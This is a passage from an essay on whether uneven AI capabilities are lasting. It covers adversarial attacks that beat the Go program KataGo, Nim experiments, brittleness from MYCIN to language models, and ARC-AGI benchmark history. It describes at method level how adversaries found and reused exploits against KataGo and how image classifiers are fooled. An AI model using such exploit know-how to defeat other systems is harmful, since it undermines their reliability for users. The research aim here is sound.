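In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network, which did better against the original attack. In games started from 24 openings in which a ring had already formed, the original adversary's attack succeeded 70% of the time against a purely convolutional network and 24% of the time against the mixed one. But Wu's constructed positions had also stopped that adversary, and Ju and colleagues didn't train a new one against their network.

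### A children's game that self-play doesn't master

Nobody knows the best move in every Go position, so it is hard to tell how many blind spots a program has. Nim is a much simpler game in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A player can find the best move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, a winning move makes every count even. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001 in binary, so the counts from left to right are 1, 2, 1 and 5. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, which leaves 2 (0010) and changes the counts to 0, 2, 2 and 4.

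In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. Its network's accuracy at telling winning positions from losing ones was about 90% with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and close to chance with seven. In the five-heap position above, the network gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%, and the search failed to identify the winning move in more than four million visits. The published percentages imply that the search tried the winning move only about nine times.

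Yet the same program opened the five-heap game perfectly. Zhou and Riis call a player that wins from the usual starting position a champion, and a player that finds the best move in any position an expert. Self-play rewards a program for becoming a champion, and a champion can often keep the game within positions it handles well.

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find the cause. When they replaced the network with a table that had a separate entry for each position, the program chose the right move about twice as often. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which makes taking one counter at a time the best strategy. The original network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training. The difficulty therefore seems to be parity, whether a count is odd or even. One hidden heap can change who is winning, so seeing the rest of a Nim board gives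 no clue about the winner, whereas seeing most of a Go board usually does.

The Nim networks were small, and Zhou and Riis don't claim that larger ones would fail. But they describe a highly trained chess program, Leela Chess Zero, that missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining over a million positions. Conventional chess programs typically find one almost instantly.

The problem in Nim has workarounds. Riis (2024) proves in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a restricted class of shallow networks can't play perfectly on boards of every size if they receive only the current position. Adding the previous position makes the task much easier. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, where every binary column has an even number of 1s, and the opponent reduces the 7 to 5. Only the twos column has changed, so the player can make it even again by reducing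 the 3 to 1, without counting the rest of the board.

In practice, giving a program more input may not be enough to make it play perfectly. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu trained programs on Connect Four and on Chomp, a relative of Nim. The programs played well but not perfectly, and adding earlier positions to the input alone didn't fix this. When the researchers also trained them on a perfect player's choices, they played Chomp perfectly and Connect Four almost perfectly.

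### Architecture, practice or learning itself

The transformer's defeats make it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness in Go. Architecture may still matter, since Ju's mixed network resisted the old attack better. Tseng and colleagues also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

They suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself practices on the positions its own style produces, so if neither side makes rings, it gets little practice at judging them. Bhatia's puzzle solver had a similar fault because its training contained almost no easy boards. The results in Chomp also fit this explanation, since better training signals removed the shortfall.

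Even after repeated training that included many games with rings, KataGo still lost when the shape changed a little, so lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. KataGo needed either a much wider variety of rings or a way to learn more from each one.

It is harder to tell whether all learned systems have such weaknesses. Image classifiers and language models also fail on inputs designed to fool them. But the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues trained or attacked all learned through AlphaZero-style self-play, so the weaknesses they found could come from that method or from machine learning in general. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying methods that train against a varied population of opponents.

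A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it might have so many faults that someone can always find another. Later results fall between the two. Most of the reliable attacks are variations on the ring, which suggests one persistent fault more than endless unrelated ones.

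### From blind spots to lasting jaggedness

KataGo can lose in positions an amateur would handle correctly. This matters more for jaggedness than the fact that it can lose at all, since no program plays Go perfectly. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, consistently do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard. Years of self-play raised KataGo's average strength far above the human level without closing this gap, which is good evidence that higher average skill doesn't close every gap by itself.

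Someone who holds the transient view can reply that nobody found this weakness by accident. Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo after its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the weakness before them. Their search took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics chip, and they could run KataGo's network as often as they liked. Such a weakness hardly matters to a player who uses KataGo to review games. It matters much more against the kind of opponents Toner described, because once one of them has found it, others can copy the method, as Pelrine did.

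Defending against fixed attacks also took relatively little computing power. In the repeated training, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defenses. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. KataGo's official networks were still far from fully protected in May 2024. The adversary that had won 47% of games against the May 2023 network won 75% against the May 2024 network after about 290 more chip-days of training.

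All of these attacks also rely on KataGo staying the same from one game to the next. A program capable of continual learning might stop losing to the ring attack after a few defeats.

The Go results show that KataGo's weaknesses differ from ours, since it loses to a trap that amateurs can easily avoid, but they don't show that people are free of such weaknesses. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. If someone could play Shin millions of times without him learning from the games, they might well find a trick that beat him every time.

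## Brittleness from expert systems to deep learning

KataGo's weakness is a recent example of brittleness, a problem AI researchers have complained about for over forty years. A brittle system performs like an expert on the cases its developers had in mind, then fails at something slightly different that most people could handle. Researchers have found brittleness in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, the image classifiers of the 2010s, and language models. If every kind of AI so far has been brittle, the next kind may be too, which would make jaggedness a lasting feature.

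### MYCIN and the cholera patient

An expert system stores specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. MYCIN, developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Doctors answered its questions about symptoms, suspected bacteria and laboratory results with single words or standard phrases. When a rule's pattern matched the facts recorded so far, MYCIN carried out the rule's action, such as asking another question or recommending an antibiotic. It scored better than practicing physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases.

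John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described the limits of the expert system MYCIN in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before then because the diarrhea needs treatment too. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not illness or death. McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning they are hard to extend beyond what their designers planned for and usually don't recognize their own limitations.

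If a doctor entered a bacterium identified too recently to be on its list, MYCIN did flag the gap by answering "unrecognized response". The cholera advice was more dangerous because it looked like any other recommendation. McCarthy thought MYCIN worked reasonably well for users with common sense, and a doctor would know to treat the diarrhea. But nobody put it into routine use, and some specialists told him it was nowhere near ready because it couldn't detect its own limitations.

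### Cyc's attempt to write down common sense

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that when specialist knowledge fails, people fall back on more general knowledge or look for an analogy. A doctor who is stuck might think of an infection as an invading army and look for ways to contain it. Expert systems had nothing to fall back on. As a remedy, the researchers planned Cyc, a huge database of everyday knowledge that people would enter by hand and other programs could use.

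One of their examples shows how much knowledge this required. Someone who reads that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened will assume that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. For a program to work this out, someone must first tell it that people react only to events they know about, that news of famous people spreads, and that Wellington had a special interest in Napoleon.

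Lenat and colleagues estimated that encoding the 30,000 articles of a desk encyclopedia would take about 150 person-years. Each article they added in 1985 required dozens of new common-sense entries. They expected this to fall to about one new entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand articles, because the database would by then contain most of what a new article assumed. They left out perceptual knowledge, such as what a scene looks like. According to Moravec, perception is among the hardest abilities to build into machines.

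Cyc outlasted its ten-year plan by decades, with a new version as late as 2017, but never became the common foundation its founders had hoped for. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which favors this kind of approach, acknowledges that Cyc's philosophy did not spread through AI research, possibly because the system was closed to outsiders. Cyc's limited adoption doesn't show that Lenat was wrong about the cause of brittleness. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) instead blames the method, because rules can hold only what experts can put into words, and much of expertise is intuition that they can't express.

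### Images that fool a classifier

Deep learning avoids this difficulty because a network learns from labeled examples instead of rules that people write. But in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that a change to a picture's pixels that people could hardly see could make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by calculating which tiny change would most increase the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not peculiar to one training run.

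Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation. Suppose a network has to tell dogs (y = 1) from cats (y = −1). A feature f is any number that the network can calculate from a picture x, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y × f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all pictures. It is robust if it stays useful after an opponent makes the most damaging change δ from a permitted set, such as changes too small for people to notice:

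E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose the shape of an animal's ears has an average score of 0.5, and an opponent can lower it by only 0.1. A faint pattern in the pixels has an average score of 0.6, but an opponent can lower it by 1. After the attack, the ears still score 0.4, but the pattern scores −0.4 and so points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it does not favor the ears over the pattern.

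To test whether such patterns are real evidence, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures very slightly until an ordinary network put them in the wrong category, then labeled them with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabeled pictures classified ordinary ones with good accuracy. It must have learned patterns that distinguish cats from dogs but that people can't see. The researchers therefore call the weakness "human-centric", since only people consider ears a more legitimate clue than pixel patterns.

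This account doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit useful patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit faults in a particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as natural features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

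Even without an attacker, image classifiers make mistakes when they rely on clues that people can see but would ignore, such as surface texture, backgrounds or the rulers beside cancerous skin lesions.

The usual defense, adversarial training, trains the network on the most damaging permitted version of each picture. Ilyas and colleagues also got good results by filtering the training pictures to keep mainly the features a robust network used. Both methods require someone to decide which changes shouldn't matter, and a network that resists those changes may still be vulnerable to others.

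### Familiar questions with a small change

Pretraining on text gave language models much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff had been entering by hand. The models' best-documented brittleness appears when someone slightly alters a familiar kind of question. One problem in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) asks how many kiwis Oliver has and mentions that five are smaller than average. Models tended to subtract those five from the total, though the kiwis' size doesn't affect the count. Irrelevant remarks like this cut the worst-affected model's accuracy by more than 65%, and OpenAI's o1-preview also did significantly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

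They had also tried changing only the names and numbers in problems, which made almost no difference to GPT-4o but seemed to hurt many smaller models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the smaller models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered problems contained larger numbers, which could account for the result in four of those eight. But with only 100 original problems, the test could easily have missed modest drops in the other twelve. The retest didn't cover the addition of irrelevant remarks, which had caused much larger drops in the original tests.

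Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced that failure inside Llama 3.3 70B. The model first removes the story, then plans which operations to perform, inserts the numbers, and calculates. The irrelevant remark disrupts the planning. Strengthening a few components involved in planning fixed about half the failures. This suggests that the model has a sensible procedure that a distraction can disrupt, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only copies.

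Newer models have similar trouble with riddles. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick by making him leave on Monday. Across 30 such pairs, nine models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 84.9% on the real riddles but 50.7% on the altered ones. People scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The more thoroughly a model had memorized a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less affected than the others. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped.

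Similarly, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models scored nearly perfectly on famous probability puzzles, but their scores fell by an average of over 20% when new wording disguised the puzzles. In a version of the Monty Hall problem where switching doors was the wrong choice, several models still recommended switching.

Ordinary rewording does much less harm. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the answers. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost to the most harmful change of each kind.

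| Model | Typos, odd spacing and similar damage | Extra symbols around the question | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o wrote the new wordings, and its tidy prose may have made some questions easier. Typos lowered every model's scores, and step-by-step reasoning helped surprisingly little, reducing Opus 4.5's average loss on damaged text from 2.79 points to 2.38.

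### Whether the three share a cause

The historical argument is that brittleness came back each time researchers changed their methods, so it will come back again. This induction is less convincing because what went wrong was not always the same.

MYCIN's advice about cholera resembles the advice to walk to the car wash. Both answers address what the question mentions but leave out an unstated requirement. MYCIN's advice deals with the bacteria but not the patient's survival, and the car-wash advice deals with the short distance but not the need to have the car there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that people discussing the car-wash question online connected it with the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In this context, the frame problem is the difficulty of working out which unstated facts matter.

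But the causes differ. MYCIN had no way to represent death. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) found that six of seven language models preferred walking however the researchers phrased the question. Yet the models favored driving more when they needed to bring the car than they did for a trip of the same length to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car affected their answers, but the short distance had a larger effect.

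Adversarial images cause a different kind of failure, in which the classifier uses evidence that people can't see. It isn't missing a fact, and a slightly altered photograph of a dog is well within its subject. Lenat's remedy wouldn't obviously have helped. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper about Cyc, includes "Inanimate objects don't get diseases" among the facts that people use without thinking. That fact might have helped the classifier that relied on rulers, but no everyday fact explains why a classifier should ignore a faint pattern of pixels.

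In all three, though, developers judge a system on a limited set of cases, and the system can pass by methods that work only on cases like those. Rules that leave out death can work for blood infections, and a memorized answer works for the original riddle. This will probably be true of future systems too, so we can expect some brittleness. But it is also true of students who cram for an exam, so we can't infer from it how much brittleness to expect.

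### Whether three cases support a forecast

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of what three cases are worth. If something has happened in s out of n cases and we knew nothing beforehand, the probability that it will happen in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

All three kinds of system were brittle, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 4/5 that the next kind will be too. If image classifiers and language models count as one case, because both are neural networks, the probability is 3/4. But the rule assumes that the next system will resemble the earlier ones, which is what people disagree about.

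The forecast also needs a definition of "brittle". If a single odd failure makes a system brittle, then every system is brittle, and so are people. If "brittle" means as brittle as the previous generation, the record suggests otherwise, because the range of things AI does well has grown enormously. MYCIN covered a small part of medicine, image classifiers sort many kinds of photographs into fixed categories, and language models can attempt almost any written question.

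The limits have become harder to see, though. Doctors could look up in MYCIN's documentation which infections it covered, but no documentation could list every riddle that a language model will get wrong. The model also rarely gives an explicit error, such as "unrecognized response", when it fails.

Someone who holds the transient view can describe the same history as steady progress. Language models understand ordinary English and can discuss illness and death, so a chatbot is very unlikely to recommend treating cholera with antibiotics alone. They can fall back on general knowledge when specialist knowledge runs out, as Lenat wanted. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models scored close to perfect on short stories that test whether readers understand what characters think and mean. On this view, general-purpose models differ in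 kind from MYCIN because they have no narrow specialty to stray from, and McCarthy's complaint that programs were hard to extend hardly applies to them.

This induction is persuasive about the change from written rules to learning, but less so about what came later. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) predicts that brittleness will remain a challenge for reasoning models and, like McCarthy, attributes it to a lack of common sense. Language models also didn't solve the problem of adversarial images, which Ilyas and colleagues predicted would last until training explicitly discouraged networks from using fragile patterns. Their forecast is more useful than the induction because it identifies a cause that developers can try to remove.

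## Predictions and measurements that would separate the two views

A forecast can favor one view of jaggedness only if the other view implies a different outcome, and many forecasts don't meet this condition. People on both sides expect most of today's known gaps to close, average scores to keep rising, and AI to do best where a program can check the answers. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day the model appeared, Marcus (2026) predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Someone who thinks jaggedness is a passing phase would expect those problems too, at least for now. The prediction would need a date and a number to count for either side.

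### The ARC-AGI series

The ARC-AGI series is a long record of people building tests that AI fails. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. The first two versions are sets of colored-grid puzzles, with harder ones in the second, and the third is a set of games without instructions. In the table, a version is saturated once an AI system scores 85%, the threshold for the foundation's grand prize.

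| Version | Launch | Human score | First AI score | Latest AI score | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 64.2% on average (harder half) | About 20% (2020) | Nearly 100% (March 2026) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 24, 2025 | At most about 53% on average | 0% | 91.25% (December 2026) | At most 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 25, 2026 | 42% of plays finished the game (public games) | 0.5% | 81.2%, or 100% with the developer's own memory software (December 2026) | 5 months with that software, not yet without it |

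The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, used brute-force search (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version of the benchmark (Maginative, *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*), and Kirgis reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro later came close to 100%. Language models without added reasoning methods scored 0% on the second version when it launched (ARC Prize, 2025). The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and Yi-Chia Chen won the next year with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

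Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were near zero at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists both models below 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Astra's results also refuted the foundation's forecast that AI would need many more moves than people even after it learned to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's memory software, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

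The scoring rule makes the rise look more sudden than it was. If people finish a level in h moves and the AI takes a moves, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above 1. Later levels count for more, and the first of five contributes only a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, in twice as many moves as people take, would therefore score 0.25/15, or 1.7%. A model can have some real ability and still score below 1%. momom2, a critic of the test on an online forum, calls the measure close to binary.

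The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of about ten people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, 145 of them successful. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another, and the private games are harder. The second version was also hard for people, who took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

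AI closed the gap with the average person on ARC-AGI-2 within about nine months of the benchmark's launch, much sooner than 20 months. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it, which gives the 53% in the table. GPT-5.2 had passed that score by around the end of 2025.

Each gap in the series closed faster than the one before, which supports the transient view. The designers also found a new gap each time, which supports the lasting view, but that result is almost guaranteed by how they search. The foundation says it wants to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, so it looks for whatever AI still can't do, and it would keep finding gaps even if their number were shrinking.

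The effort needed to find a gap is a better sign of whether gaps are becoming rare. Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in a single-author paper. For the third, the ARC Prize Foundation set up a game studio, wrote its own game engine, and had 486 people try 414 candidate games, of which 135 made it into the test. The extra work may not mean that gaps were harder to find, because games take longer to build than the grids in the first version, and the foundation screened candidates mainly for whether people could finish them. It would help to know how many ideas the designers dropped because models could already handle them.

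A single sentence about a car wash was enough to expose a gap in AI capabilities. Researchers can compare over time how much effort it takes to find such gaps only if they keep the same standard for what counts as a gap.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test the ability to invent new ideas. Models will almost certainly do badly on it at first and better later, but both views predict this pattern, so it won't separate them. If most people can't invent the required ideas either, a low AI score won't be evidence of a gap between AI and people.

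### How long gaps last without targeted training

A gap's survival time is the time from its discovery until a general-purpose model matches the average adult on new items of the same kind. By this measure, the gap on ARC-AGI-2 lasted about nine months, and the common-sense gap on SimpleBench lasted at least a year and a half. The clock-reading gap was still open a year after ClockBench launched. Averaging only the closed gaps would underestimate survival time, because it would leave out the gaps that may take longest to close.

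These times also reflect both general improvement and deliberate fixes for particular weaknesses. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that training on the first two versions, intentional or not, raised scores. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the standard ARC code for colors (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization* cites an analysis by the company Poetiq in which many models did much worse on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones.

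One easy way to rule out targeted training is to write a test and run it on existing models. The photograph and video questions by Guo and colleagues come close to this. On those questions, the gap between Claude Opus and people shrank by about 30% between version 4.8 and version 5.5, two releases later.

If each release adds the same number of points, five more releases would close the remaining gap. If each release instead closes the same share of the remaining gap, Opus would still be about 20 points short after five more.

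### Selection, tools and moving baselines

Testing models on questions chosen because an earlier model failed them can make progress appear where there was none. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a researcher keeps the 500 it got wrong. An equally good successor will get about half of those right, so the score appears to rise from 0 to 50%. Running the original model again on the same 500 questions would reveal the error, because it would also get about half right. To learn how common gaps are, researchers also need tasks chosen without looking at AI results. They could draw tasks at random from an existing catalog, such as the US government's list of 232 work activities that Morris and colleagues mention.

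Software around the model can matter more than the model's own reasoning. At the "none" reasoning setting, Astra scored 35.2% with the foundation's standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 96.7% with OpenAI's software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal reports that in December Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard setup and 97.5% with Google's own.

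A more specialized program from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

A fair comparison would test both people and models with and without tools. The foundation's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so their results are comparable only with those of a model that had neither. Researchers should also rerun old models with the newest software. Any improvement in an old model's score comes from the software, and only the rest of the new model's gain over the old score comes from the new model itself.

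Human baselines change too. After launch, the foundation changed the baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player among those who finished it, and raised the cap on a level's score. Together these changes added only about half a percentage point, but requiring that the average person finish a level, rather than at least two people, would matter far more. Keeping every person's raw results and rescoring all models, old and new, against the same people would solve this problem. Testing a small new sample every few years would show whether people themselves had changed, perhaps by coming to rely on AI.

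### What each view predicts

The table assumes these controls. "Current reading" gives the nearest available evidence, which usually lacks them.

| Measure | Transient view expects | Lasting view expects | Current reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| J over successive models on a fixed, unpublished task list | Falls to an ordinary person's level, around 0.84 | Stays well above that, or rises | No long series; one two-task example fell from 1.50 to 0.91 |
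| Survival of new gaps without targeted training | Shortens with each generation | Many stay open until someone trains on them | Claude Opus closed about 30% of one gap in two releases |
| Effort to build a test that people pass and models fail | Rises until searches come back empty | Stays affordable | Higher for ARC-AGI, but one-sentence failures still turn up |
| Error consistency at matched accuracy | Approaches the level between two people | Stays below it | A few models reach it on silhouettes, with no steady trend |
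| Cost of finding an exploit in a superhuman system | Outgrows any attacker's budget | Stays a fraction of the cost of building the system | 14% of KataGo's training compute in the first attack; later defenses also failed |
| Profile once systems learn continually | Weak abilities improve most, so J falls with use | Systems specialize, so J stays level or rises | No test yet of a widely used system that keeps updating its weights |

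Some measures are more informative than others. The list for J needs many tasks, with items hard enough to challenge the best experts, to avoid the problems of the two-test Gemini example.

Error consistency is the least decisive measure, because a system with even capabilities can still make strange mistakes. Such mistakes would be evidence against the view that machine minds will become humanlike, but not against the claim that jaggedness disappears. For exploits, researchers have to compare their cost with what real attackers can spend.

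A test of continual learning should compare two copies of one system, one that keeps learning and one that stays frozen. Both would spend six months on the same varied jobs and then take tests on tasks neither had worked on. If only the practiced skills improved, learning on the job would have produced a specialist. The result would support the transient view only if the weak and unpracticed skills improved as well.

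### An experiment with sealed gaps

The most decisive study would use a coin toss to choose which gaps the developers hear about. An independent group would first hire 40 people who had never designed AI tests. Each would get 200 hours with the strongest general-purpose models from three companies, along with activities drawn at random from the work catalog and from a survey of how people spend their day. They would look for tasks that most adults can do on a computer but none of the three models can.

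A candidate task would count as a gap if 50 ordinary adults averaged at least 80% on 20 fresh versions of it and each model failed at least half of them. The fresh versions would screen out one-off mistakes. People and models would get the same instructions, and the group would test with and without tools. It would record the hours spent finding each gap and stop at 200. If 8,000 hours of searching produced only a handful, that alone would be strong evidence for the transient view.

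Next, the group would sort the gaps into sets of about four that seemed to need the same ability, such as reading different kinds of dials. For each set, a coin toss would decide whether the group published all the gaps and sent examples to the companies, or kept them all sealed. Splitting a set would spoil the comparison, because training on published examples of clocks might also help models read the sealed pressure gauges. The group would report gaps that could put people in danger directly to the companies and remove them from the study.

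The group would test the companies' newest models on fresh versions of the questions every six months for three years. Contracts would bar the companies from storing the questions. A gap would count as closed when one model matched the original adults' average in two rounds in a row. Once a year, new searchers would repeat the search on the newest models under the same rules. The group would also track J on 200 activities chosen at random, whether or not models failed at them.

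Two hundred gaps are enough to detect a large effect. If one gap closes, the others in its set will be more likely to close too. With four gaps per set and a correlation of 0.2 within sets, 200 gaps therefore carry as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 125 independent ones, or about 62 in each group. If 80% of the published gaps closed and 60% of the sealed ones did, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16.

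The group should announce in advance what would count against each view, so that neither side can move the thresholds later. The results would count against the transient view if fewer than half of the sealed gaps closed within three years, new gaps took at most twice as many hours to find as at the start, and J had not fallen. They would count against the lasting view if at least 80% of the sealed gaps closed, new ones took ten times as long to find, and J fell to the level of an ordinary person. These thresholds are judgment calls.

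A mixed result is quite possible. Sealed gaps might close quickly while searchers keep finding new ones just as easily, which is roughly what happened in the ARC-AGI series. J on the random activities would then matter most, because it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding failures.

The hardest problem to control is that the companies' own testers might find a sealed gap and train on it, which would make general improvement look stronger than it was. At the end of the study, the companies could search their training data for the sealed tasks, and the group could repeat the analysis without the gaps that turned up.
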